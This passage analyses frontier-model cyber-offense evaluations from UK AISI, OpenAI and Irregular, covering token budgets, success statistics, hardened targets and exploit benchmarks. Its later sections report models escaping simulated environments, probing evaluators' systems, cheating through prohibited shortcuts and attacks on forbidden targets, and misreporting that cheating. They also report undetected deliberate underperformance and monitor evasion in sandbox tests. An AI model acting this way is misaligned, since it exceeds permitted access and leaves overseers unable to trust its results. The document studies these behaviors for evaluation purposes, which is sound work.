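In April, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached the token limit, and expected further gains beyond it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a later paper by researchers at the institute, compared five models on The Last Ones, with five attempts each. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, the later version of Mythos Preview, had leveled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while Mythos Preview probably leveled off because it had already completed most of the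 range.

This does not contradict the April finding, which concerned the earlier version of Mythos Preview. It does depend heavily on what counts as leveling off. McFadyen and colleagues measured the growth between half the limit and the full limit:

g = (y(100M) − y(50M)) / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the average percentage of steps completed at a given number of tokens. They treated a model as level if g was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. But with five attempts at 32 steps, one extra step in a single attempt raises y by 0.6 points and g by about 2. A model therefore counted as still improving if just one of its five attempts gained one step in the second half of the budget.

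That is a low bar, so "still improving" gives little indication of how much a larger budget would help. Leveling off is ambiguous too, because it can mean that a model usually completes the attack early and has no more steps to gain.

McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined were still improving at a limit of 50 million tokens on UK AISI's short, self-contained challenges. But on a benchmark of software-engineering problems, nearly doubling the usual budget, to 30 million tokens, raised scores by only 0.3 percentage points.

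The shape of the curve also determines how an attacker should divide a fixed token budget. Suppose a model never finishes a range within 10 million tokens but finishes 30% of the time within 100 million. An attacker with 100 million tokens would have a 30% chance of success with one long attempt and no chance with ten short ones. A tester who capped each attempt at 10 million tokens would wrongly record the ability as absent, however many times they repeated the test.

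Once more tokens stop raising a model's success rate, starting a new attempt is better than continuing the old one. If a model finishes 60% of the time within 50 million tokens and gains nothing after that, one attempt of 100 million tokens has a 60% chance of success, but two attempts of 50 million have an 84% chance of at least one success.

A full-length attempt on a range, at 100 million tokens, costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to UK AISI. Showing that a success rate is below 1% takes 299 straight failures, which would cost about $25,000 with Opus 4.6 and about $360 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Token prices are therefore a weak reason to stop after ten attempts, though running time and staffing may be good ones.

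Attackers benefit from the same prices. If DeepSeek V4-Pro could finish a range like this once in 200 attempts, a ten-attempt test would probably miss it, but a success would cost an attacker about $240 on average.

### More tasks solved, or the same tasks solved more often

A model can improve by completing attacks that its predecessor never completed, or by completing the same attacks more often. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately on the short challenges. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts, then measured how often the model solved the tasks within its reach. Newer models did better on both measures, especially on harder tasks.

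Requiring two successes guards against flukes but also hides unreliable abilities. A model that solves a task 10% of the time would meet the requirement only 8% of the time, and one that solves it 30% of the time would meet it a little less than half the time. Some of the growth in reach may therefore come from models getting better at tasks that earlier models could already solve occasionally.

OpenAI tests models on its own range of 15 scenarios and counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts. It reported combined pass rates of 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex (12 scenarios), 73% for GPT-5.4 (11) and 93% for GPT-5.5 (14). An older model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had passed eight.

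The dip in the middle comes entirely from the one scenario that went from pass to fail and back to pass, so it could easily be chance. All three models passed 11 of the other scenarios, and all three failed one. Their 48 failures on that one are stronger evidence of a missing ability than GPT-5.4's 16 failures on the scenario where results changed.

OpenAI attributed GPT-5.5's higher score to the model's "persistence at exploitation". If that is right, the improvement was at least partly in reliability, because a model that keeps going after a setback will finish more attempts even without new technical skill.

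With 14 of 15 scenarios passed, the range can measure little further progress. OpenAI's later list of automated cyber tests for GPT-6 Astra did not include it.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench gives a better view of reliability because Irregular publishes both the number of scenarios a model solved and its average success rate. Irregular says in *CyScenarioBench* that it bases the scenarios on real incidents but builds each environment from scratch, and that it keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot have seen the answers in training. Models must plan across many stages and recover from their own mistakes. Irregular acknowledges that simulated environments cannot fully reproduce real ones and that its measurement of how errors accumulate is still coarse.

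The last column of this table divides the overall success rate among the solved scenarios only, assuming that every scenario counts equally.

| Model | Solved at least once | Average success rate | Average on solved scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 11 | 9% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 11 | 26% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 11 | 28% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 59% | 66% |

From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the number of solved scenarios rose by less than half, but the success rate on solved scenarios doubled, so most of the gain was in reliability. Astra solved more scenarios than Sol and solved them more reliably. The newer report, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, uses ten scenarios instead of 11 and gives Sol's average as 27%, so the change in the benchmark can explain very little of Astra's lead.

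GPT-5.5 and Sol each solved seven scenarios. Irregular reported that Sol solved one that GPT-5.5 had not, so GPT-5.5 must also have solved one that Sol had not. The two models are very similar, so a good explanation, as on OpenAI's range, is that both had a low success rate on these scenarios and happened to solve different ones.

Astra solved nine scenarios, eight of which earlier OpenAI models had already solved at least once. On this benchmark, the improvement from Sol to Astra therefore came mostly from unreliable abilities becoming more reliable. Astra's results against real, hardened software may have come about differently, because the benchmark tests planning and persistence more than the discovery of new flaws.

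### The missing defender

The most important limitation of UK AISI's two original ranges is that they have no active defender or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

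Even a mediocre defender could greatly reduce a model's chance of completing a 32-step attack. If each step had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shut the model out, the model would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time, and a success rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. The real effect would probably be larger, because a model that tries several things at each step has several chances to be detected. More tokens would also help less, since they mostly let the model make more attempts.

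Failure on an undefended range is therefore more informative about hardened targets than success is, because a model that can't take over an unmonitored network is unlikely to take over the same network when someone is monitoring it. However, a model that fails on the range might still succeed against a real network, which may offer an easier way in than the set sequence of weaknesses that UK AISI's designers arranged.

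*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research institute RAND, recommends that evaluations include active defenders. UK AISI announced in April that it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions, and repeated the plan in May. The ranges it used in July to compare open-weight models still had no defenders.

Sol never completed the UK AISI range with antivirus software, which seems to be one of the newer, harder ranges. That failure and Sol's 7 of 10 on the weakly defended network are the closest public comparison of the same model with and without basic defenses. The two ranges were only broadly similar in difficulty, so the defenses may not explain the whole gap.

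One of OpenAI's 15 scenarios temporarily locks out a model that sets off too many defenses at once. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed every attempt at it, but GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once. Irregular's scenarios include monitoring tools that react to the attacker, so Astra's 59% came from an environment with some active defenses. But Irregular does not say how strict the monitoring is or how often it stopped a model, which makes it hard to compare these simulated networks with a well-run company's.

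In late July, UK AISI began a more ambitious test in which models had to get through three connected simulated networks. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that UK AISI stopped the test after GPT-5.6 Sol and models from another company took actions outside the simulated environment. The report gives no scores.

The best available evidence on whether models are learning to avoid detection comes from Irregular's Atomic suite, a set of short tasks in network attacks, vulnerability research and evasion. Astra averaged 100% in both network attacks and vulnerability research, where Sol had averaged 94% and 85%, respectively. In evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. GPT-5.5 had scored 54%.

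Irregular's first report on Sol gave its evasion score as 56%. The later figure is five points lower, and Irregular has not explained why. That gap is larger than the difference between Sol and Astra, so the evasion scores show no clear trend. In the multi-stage scenarios, by contrast, the success rate more than doubled from Sol to Astra.

Results on individual tasks may have changed even though the average stayed flat. Astra solved 20 of the suite's 22 tasks at least once. It never failed in the other two areas, so both unsolved tasks must have been in evasion. Sol and GPT-5.5 had each solved all 22. If the tasks were the same, Astra failed two that weaker models could sometimes complete and did better than Sol on the rest.

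## Tests against real, hardened software

Every cyber range has a route to the objective because its designers built one in, but real software may not have one. If a model spends days on a current browser and finds nothing it can use, it may lack the skill, or that version may contain no flaw that anyone could exploit in the time available. This makes failure harder to interpret than on a range, but success is easier to interpret because an exploit that works on the official release of a browser should also work on the copies people use every day.

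Since April 2026, OpenAI has tested three successive models on whether they can produce a complete, working exploit for widely used, hardened software. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded. But OpenAI changed the test between Sol and Astra, which complicates the comparison.

### Leads without a complete exploit

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 and Sol with VulnLMP, which it calls its most open-ended internal evaluation of cyber risk. The model receives the source code of widely deployed programs, including browsers, and can follow many lines of investigation in parallel for days. It has to decide where to look, discard misleading results and try to turn a bug into something an attacker could use.

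OpenAI grades the findings by how much they prove. Many bugs do nothing worse than crash a program, so a crash counts only as a lead. A finding gets a higher grade only if it is reproducible and OpenAI's own checking system, rather than the model, produces the evidence that the bug has security consequences.

GPT-5.5 found credible leads in hardened targets and sometimes gained partial control over how a program behaved, but it never produced a full exploit. OpenAI concluded that the model was limited mainly by its judgment in developing exploits, not by the breadth of its search. GPT-5.5 had trouble deciding which leads deserved a lot of effort, turning crashes into controlled effects, and recognizing bugs that could only cause crashes.

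Sol's result less than three months later was much the same, and OpenAI explained it in almost identical words. However, OpenAI reported that Sol used fewer tokens to tell promising leads from dead ends, and that it gained a controlled effect from a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program. The second improvement is weak evidence because it is a single case, but it shows progress on the step that OpenAI had identified as the bottleneck.

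OpenAI reported no working exploits of "critical severity" in "standard configurations", so the models may still have produced less serious exploits or ones that work only in unusual configurations. OpenAI also didn't publish the number of targets or runs, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on either model's success rate. Even 20 failed campaigns would be compatible with a success rate of 14%, and there may have been fewer, because campaigns that last for days are expensive.

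It is also unclear how autonomous these campaigns were. OpenAI wrote that both models worked within campaigns "supervised and redirected over time", but did not say whether people or software redirected them. If people did, Sol failed with a kind of help that Astra later managed without, which would make the difference between the two models more impressive.

### Astra's browser and kernel exploits

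OpenAI retired VulnLMP before publishing its assessment of Astra. It replaced VulnLMP with new automated benchmarks and long tests on real software that its own security experts supervised. Astra received a goal and the target's source code and then worked alone. The experts could not give it ideas or direct its research.

Astra produced working exploits for two targets.

| Target | Time taken | Result |
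|---|---|---|
| Browser, in a build that lacked some production protections | 29 hours | Ran code outside the browser's sandbox |
| The same browser, official stable release | 12 more hours | Adapted the exploit successfully |
| Operating-system kernel, in a hardened configuration | Under 12 hours | Raised an ordinary user's access to full control |

A browser's sandbox is the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and an attacker who controls it has control of the whole machine. OpenAI said in its earlier announcement that the browser exploit took effect when the browser opened a file. The kernel exploit requires more initial access, because the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. Each was a complete exploit of one piece of software, not an end-to-end attack on an organization.

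The experts, not Astra, noticed the missing protections and asked for the second version of the browser exploit. Their request set a new goal without advising Astra how to reach it, so it seems compatible with the rules. An attacker working without experts would probably have learned the same thing by trying the exploit on an ordinary copy of the browser.

OpenAI's three accounts of these results differ in two details. The September 1 announcement says Astra combined several flaws to take control of the operating system, but the system card says it found several and used one. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, refers to "hardened browsers" and "hardened operating-systems", while the card describes one of each. This second difference matters because one condition for OpenAI's Critical threshold is exploits in "many" hardened systems. The card describes its targets as "including" a browser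 and a kernel, so there may have been others, but it reports results only for these two.

OpenAI doesn't report testing Sol in the same way, so some of the difference between Sol's failure and Astra's success could be due to how the models were tested. Sol probably didn't fail for lack of time, since its campaigns also lasted days and Astra needed only 41 hours for both versions of the browser. Benchmarks on which both models attempted the same tasks provide better evidence that Astra itself was stronger.

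### One success and an unknown number of failures

OpenAI has not published how many runs failed in the browser and kernel tests. Astra may have succeeded on its first attempt at each, or OpenAI may have chosen the two best results from many more. Either way, a single success proves that the ability exists, but the success rates would be very different.

| Attempts that produced one success | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
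|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 5 | 0.5% to 72% |
| 20 | 0.1% to 25% |
| 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |

One success shows that a model can break a hardened browser, and a tester who only wants to know that may reasonably stop there. The absence of a count therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI hid failures.

Astra's average time to produce a browser exploit could also be much shorter or longer than 29 hours. Suppose this was the only run and Astra had the same chance of success in every hour of work. If the average time to a success is m hours, the chance of succeeding within 29 hours is 1 − e^(−29/m). At the same 95% level, a success at 29 hours is then compatible with an average anywhere from about 8 hours to 48 days.

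A low success rate may not be very reassuring here, because an attacker can fail repeatedly on a private copy of a browser without anyone noticing. A single success gives the attacker an exploit that may work on many computers until the browser's maintainers fix the flaw and users install the update.

How often a model produces a working exploit is therefore different from how often that exploit works when someone uses it. A model that succeeds in one campaign out of fifty is unreliable, but the resulting exploit might work nearly every time. The model's success rate mainly determines an attacker's costs, while the exploit's success rate determines how many victims are at risk. OpenAI hasn't published either rate for Astra's browser and kernel exploits.

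### Benchmarks built from known flaws

OpenAI ran several automated benchmarks, each with many tasks, on both Sol and Astra. Most begin with a flaw researchers have already found, so they test only part of what Astra did to the browser. These are the scores on OpenAI's launch page.

| Benchmark | What the model must do | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known browser-engine flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
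| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 recent browser-engine flaws | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer interruptions | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in various software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find and trigger 183 browser-engine flaws | 79.1% | 85.4% |

ExploitBench uses V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a description of a flaw and the patch that fixed it. OpenAI awards partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit if the model can run code of its choice in any of five attempts. V8 keeps many of its normal protections, but the test does not include a complete browser.

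Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. One success in five attempts is enough for full credit on a flaw, so a perfect score doesn't mean that every attempt succeeded. A model that succeeded in 56% of its attempts on each flaw would have an even chance of a perfect score.

OpenAI also suspects that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, OpenAI gave Astra the details of a flaw from 2023, but it failed to build a working exploit. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and exploited that. Knowledge of old flaws could help an attacker whose victim hasn't updated a browser for years, but it is useless against a hardened target because current patches have removed those flaws.

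To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. OpenAI says Sol's score is artificially low because it often reached the benchmark's turn limit. With settings that caused fewer interruptions, Sol scored 11.5%.

Contamination may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because OpenAI changed other things as well. Some of the newer flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's conditions, and the targets include official Chrome releases. The scoring also appears to be stricter. All three scores are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be if OpenAI had averaged ten attempts at each of the 20 flaws. The old rule gave full credit for a flaw if at least one of five attempts succeeded, so a model with a 39% success rate on every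 flaw would have scored about 92%.

Sol couldn't produce a complete browser exploit in OpenAI's tests, but it could sometimes exploit a recent flaw it was given, so its ability at this narrower task was unreliable rather than absent. Astra succeeded between three and seven times as often, depending on which of Sol's scores one uses. Although the task supplied a known flaw, Astra also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits.

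Each ExploitGym task gives the model a flaw and an example that triggers it. Of the 869 tasks, 181 target V8, 186 target the Linux kernel, and the rest target ordinary programs. OpenAI gives no partial credit, and an AI judge checks that the model exploited the intended flaw. Astra would have failed this check when it substituted the 2024 flaw. The version OpenAI used also keeps the test environment offline, which is sensible given that agents working on ExploitGym had compromised systems at an outside company, Hugging Face.

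OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* described the exploitation task in ExploitBench as harder than ExploitGym because its targets have more protections. Yet Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Generous scoring and contamination probably explain much of this reversal, which is a good reason not to treat either percentage as a measure of how often Astra can attack hardened software.

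SEC-Bench Pro offers a more useful comparison because it requires the model to find a flaw from limited information and show that it can trigger it, but not to build an exploit. Astra led Sol by only about six percentage points on that benchmark. Its lead was twice as large on ExploitGym and much larger on the recent browser flaws. This pattern is consistent with OpenAI's earlier conclusion from VulnLMP that Sol was good at finding flaws but lacked the skill to turn them into exploits.

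SRE-Bench tests a supporting skill, working out what a program does without its source code. It uses privately written programs, so contamination should not be a problem. Sol solved 55.9% of the 262 tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the tasks had all been equally hard for it, four attempts would have brought its score to about 96%, so it must have consistently failed many of them. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four. It therefore solved at least 80 tasks that Sol had failed four times, a much broader gain than its single newly solved scenario on Irregular's CyScenarioBench.

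### Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's specialized models

Results for Anthropic's models suggest that OpenAI was catching up with Anthropic until Astra. gentic.news reported that Mythos Preview, with occasional hints from people, reached the top tier of ExploitBench, full code execution, on 21 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 reached it on two. Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of 16 points with the hints and 9.55 when fully autonomous, so human help made little difference on this benchmark. It may matter more in a search through a whole browser, where there are far more dead ends to avoid.

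In June, OpenAI described Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. By September, later Mythos models scored about the same as Sol on ExploitGym. OpenAI lists 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 28.4% for Fable 5, but notes that both scores come from Mythos, the version of Fable with fewer safeguards. The score listed for Fable 5.1 differs from Sol's by about one task out of 869. Astra leads both by 12 points, a gap far too large to be chance.

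Specializing an existing model can change the ranking. OpenAI built GPT-5.5-Cyber from GPT-5.5 for security work. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, it scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. That is higher than Sol's later score and close to Astra's, although OpenAI tested Astra on a revised version of the benchmark. The differences were much smaller on CyberGym, the vulnerability benchmark in Neowin's headline, where GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, Mythos 5 83.8% and GPT-5.5 81.8%.

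The improvement on ExploitGym could come from more skill or from fewer refusals. Either way, GPT-5.5's score understated what a version of the same model could do. But specialization does not raise every score. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol at finding and reporting flaws, and thinks this is because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

### Sandbox Bench

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench comes closer to testing whether a model can both find and exploit a flaw. Its 22 targets resemble components of OpenAI's internal systems. They include software that runs other programs, software that reads files, and proxies that control outgoing network traffic. The model receives the source code and must recover a protected piece of data. All but one of the flaws are zero-days.

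| Type of target | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runtimes, which run other programs | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| File parsers | 0 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Outgoing-traffic proxies | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

A difference this large is unlikely to be luck (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.004). The result is evidence that Astra is considerably better than Sol at attacking unfamiliar software, and it is free of the contamination that affects ExploitBench.

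The test is weaker evidence about fully protected systems. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on the runtimes alone, because containers, operating systems and virtual machines provide further layers behind them. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of attempts per target or say who found the zero-days. If Astra or a closely related model found them, the choice of targets would favor Astra.

### FrontierCyber by difficulty

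Irregular's *FrontierCyber* benchmark covers a wider range of real targets, including phones, databases, browsers and networks. Each challenge has a fixed starting position and a fixed objective, such as reading a protected file. The testers don't plant a flaw or suggest a route. To prove it succeeded, the model must recover a hidden value that is available only once it reaches the objective.

Irregular also looks for partial progress. For example, it installed an app with a unique name on one phone. If that name appears in the reasoning of a model with access only to the phone's browser, the model has probably obtained information the browser should not reveal. This would point to a real flaw even if the model never completed the attack.

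Because nobody knows the solution in advance, Irregular has to predict each challenge's difficulty. It considers, for example, how closely other researchers have examined the code, how strong the protections are and how many flaws an attacker would probably have to combine. The highest of the four difficulty levels is Elite.

| Predicted difficulty | Sol, first report | Sol, second report | Astra, second report |
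|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 44 (11%) | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 10 of 77 (13%) | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 4 of 67 (6%) | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Irregular compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time, because it updates the benchmark as software changes and challenges can become easier when flaws become public. The difference between the two columns for Sol should therefore not be read as progress. Tested under the same conditions, Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. Comparing Astra's result with Sol's first one would instead suggest a fourfold increase in the success rate.

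The difficulty levels only partly predict how well models do. In the second report, both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium, and Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Irregular accepts that some individual predictions will be wrong and judges a model by its results across the whole set.

The failures on Elite challenges are therefore hard to interpret. Seven failures in seven challenges are compatible with a success rate of up to 35%. If Astra had been as good at Elite challenges as at Hard ones, it would have failed all seven only about 3% of the time, so Elite challenges seem to be harder for it. For Sol, the same calculation gives 27%, so its zero at the Elite level is no evidence of a limit beyond what the lower levels already showed.

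Some of Irregular's challenges also require the model to exploit a known flaw in a realistic configuration. Irregular doesn't say how many of these Astra solved, so the 86 solved challenges can't be read as a count of zero-days. Irregular did report that Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One let an attacker with network access to a widely used database run commands on the server.

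Irregular estimated that, across all its benchmarks, Astra's cost per success would be about a third of Sol's if the two models' tokens were priced the same. But Astra launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for Sol. At those prices, a success with Astra would cost roughly 55% to 65% as much as one with Sol, which is still a substantial saving for an attacker who has to pay for many failures.

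### "Hardened" and "fully hardened"

Irregular found that Astra never broke a "fully hardened" target, which still has to be reconciled with OpenAI's browser and kernel results. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software-security company Socket, cautions that Irregular's results came from a separate evaluation, but it isn't obvious which difference between the evaluations matters most.

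Irregular does not define "fully hardened". The term must mean more than having current patches, because Astra attacked an up-to-date phone and the latest release of a database. It could mean the Elite challenges, or targets with every layer of protection switched on. Irregular's browser result gives some support to the second reading. Astra ran code inside the affected part of a common browser, but the testers had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such code. Irregular notes that a complete attack would have required another exploit to escape the sandbox.

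Astra escaped the sandbox in OpenAI's browser test. Irregular's results on browsers differ from OpenAI's only if Irregular also tested a browser with its sandbox on and Astra failed. Irregular hasn't published a list of its challenges that would show whether this happened.

Irregular's wording also changed between models, from limitations against "hardened" targets in its report on Sol to limitations against "fully hardened" ones in its report on Astra. This may reflect real progress, but without definitions of these terms, it could equally be a change in wording alone.

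Even a precise definition of "hardened" would have to account for the delay between a fix and its release. In one of Irregular's tests, Sol exploited a flaw that the maintainers had fixed in their source code 55 minutes before the test began. Sol succeeded five hours after the fix, but users had to wait four days for a release that included it. During those four days, a system with every available update installed would have counted as hardened by the usual definition, but it would still have been exposed to a flaw whose fix was public.

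The teams also worked under different conditions. OpenAI concentrated on a few targets, supplied their source code and let Astra work on the browser for more than a day. It also gave Astra access to the web, while Irregular kept its tests off the public internet. Irregular's tests covered 226 challenges, and it hasn't published the time or token limit for each one. Those limits matter because a test that stops after ten hours would miss an attack that takes 41.

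These differences make OpenAI's result better evidence that the ability exists, but Irregular's result gives a better idea of how widely it extends. OpenAI's result covers two targets that its testers chose. Astra failed to solve 140 challenges in Irregular's test, which shows that it doesn't succeed against everything it attacks, at least with the effort Irregular allowed.

The number of attempts could explain the rest. Suppose Astra has a 10% chance of breaking a very well-protected target in one run, and that "fully hardened" means the seven Elite challenges. If OpenAI made ten runs against its browser, it would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. If Irregular made one run at each Elite challenge, it would have about a 48% chance of no successes. Both teams' results would then be unsurprising, and Astra would be able to break such targets, but not reliably.

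## When a failure or a success comes from the test

The statistics described earlier assume that every attempt is a fair test of the model. In practice, a model may fail because it refused the task or because the task was broken, and it may pass because it found the answer somewhere it had no permission to look. Suppose a model's true success rate is p. If something unrelated to its ability spoils a share b of its attempts, and testers wrongly count a share c of all attempts as successes, then

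measured success rate = (1 − b) × p + c.

When there are no false successes, c is zero and the score is a lower bound on the true rate. A model that would succeed 20% of the time but refuses half its attempts scores 10%. When c is above zero, the score may be too high, and a model with no ability can score 5%. The two errors can also cancel out and give the right score by accident.

More attempts don't fix either error. A model that always refuses will fail whether it gets ten attempts or 299, and the 1% upper bound calculated from 299 failures would be meaningless as a limit on its ability.

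### Refusals and weak tools

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and many also run classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Evaluators who want to measure a model's maximum capability ask for versions without these filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* on July 2026 tests in which models took unauthorized actions on the internet, developers let the institute disable the filters because it is a trusted testing partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms this for its model Mythos 5. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version.

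A model may still refuse a task after testers switch off its filters. UK AISI tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitoring program. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of episodes, even though UK AISI was using a pre-release version with the safeguards off. UK AISI excluded the refusals and found that 45% of the remaining attempts succeeded undetected. Earlier models had all scored below 15%.

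If UK AISI had counted the refusals as failures, the score would have been about 16%, and Mythos 5.2 might have looked little better than its predecessors. Both figures are useful, because the lower one shows how the model behaved and the higher one is closer to what it could do if it never refused. But the higher one could be wrong if the model mostly refused the episodes that were hardest, or easiest, for it.

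Refusals matter even more in small tests. Ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. If six of the ten were refusals, only four attempts tested the model's ability, and the upper limit rises to 53%.

A model can also fail because it has worse tools than a real attacker would. UK AISI used to give models open internet access in its cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it. After the July incident, it began to require a specific reason for granting access, and it is building finer network controls into its ranges. The precaution is sensible, but a model that can no longer download a tool it needs may score lower, so results from before and after the change may not be comparable.

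The software that connects a model to the test can matter as much as the model's tools. Sol's score on recent browser flaws doubled when it was interrupted less often. A low token budget can also hide an ability. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, for outside assessments. This is good practice because a developer usually knows better than an outside tester how to get its model to work well.

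### Broken tasks and deliberate underperformance

A configuration error once made one of UK AISI's cyber tasks impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually tried to get into UK AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert. The July tests comprised 122 runs by seven models, and errors in some of the prompts led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. UK AISI is now adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and that the intended solution works.

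Such errors can affect published scores. OpenAI misconfigured HealthBench, a medical benchmark, when it tested GPT-6 Astra, and revised the results 19 days after publishing them.

A task that every model fails may be very hard or broken. On OpenAI's 15-scenario cyber range, three successive models failed one scenario 48 times in total, and either could explain it. The quickest way to find out whether the scenario works is to have a human expert complete it. Otherwise testers have to wait for a better model, as happened with The Last Ones, UK AISI's corporate-network range. Mythos Preview completed that range in April 2026, which ruled out an impossible range as the reason earlier models had failed.

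On a set of very difficult exploitation problems, much of Astra's written reasoning about the test concerned whether the task was impossible on purpose. A model that wrongly concludes this may stop early and fail a task it could have solved.

A model could also fail on purpose. OpenAI reports that Astra, when prompted to, can deliberately underperform in evaluations without monitors detecting it. This does not mean that Astra held back in its cyber tests. The possibility matters more for Astra's failures, such as those on Irregular's "fully hardened" targets, than for its successful browser and kernel exploits.

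In December 2025, UK AISI published a test of ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance. Research like this helps evaluators choose a method, but readers of a particular score still need to know which method the evaluators used on that model and what they found.

### Prohibited shortcuts and grading errors

Cyber tests often ask a model to retrieve a flag, a hidden string of characters that it should be able to reach only by completing the attack. Retrieving the flag is good evidence that the model reached something, but it doesn't show how the model got there.

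In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined sometimes tried a prohibited shortcut in its cyber tests without being prompted to. UK AISI defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

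The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for each model.

| Model | Runs with an attempted shortcut |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the differences among OpenAI's three models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. UK AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and thinks training methods have a large influence on cheating. It used another AI model to find the shortcuts and treats the rates as lower bounds because that model may have missed some.

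These are rates of attempted cheating, and most attempts may not have affected any score. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. Without such a review, even a few successful shortcuts could greatly inflate results. If one in ten of Sol's attempted shortcuts worked and nobody noticed, about 1.3% of its runs would be false successes. Sol would then have an 18% chance of passing a test that requires only one success in 16 attempts, even if it couldn't do the task properly.

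Testers have to examine what a model did, because they can't rely on it to report its own cheating. When UK AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. The Decoder reports that Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorized action in 40% of cases, and that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all in 87%.

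To measure this behavior, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym and put a second flag in the infrastructure around the test, where the model had no permission to go. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on this forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time. A grader that accepted either flag could have ranked Sol far above Astra.

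Cheating is harder to score in cyber tests than in most others, because breaking into the wrong system still shows some hacking ability. OpenAI says that reaching the forbidden flag took about as much work as some of the easier ExploitGym problems. If a model reached it, recording only that the model failed the assigned task would omit evidence that it could attack a weaker target.

Graders make mistakes as well, so someone usually needs to read the transcript when a result is disputed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tentative tests in which an automated grader accused Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The model's solutions used different numbers from the ones it had reported, but the accusations looked like grading errors at first because its account of its work seemed honest. In one of OpenAI's monitoring tests, on the other hand, staff read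 the apparent misses and found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader.

### METR's three estimates for Sol

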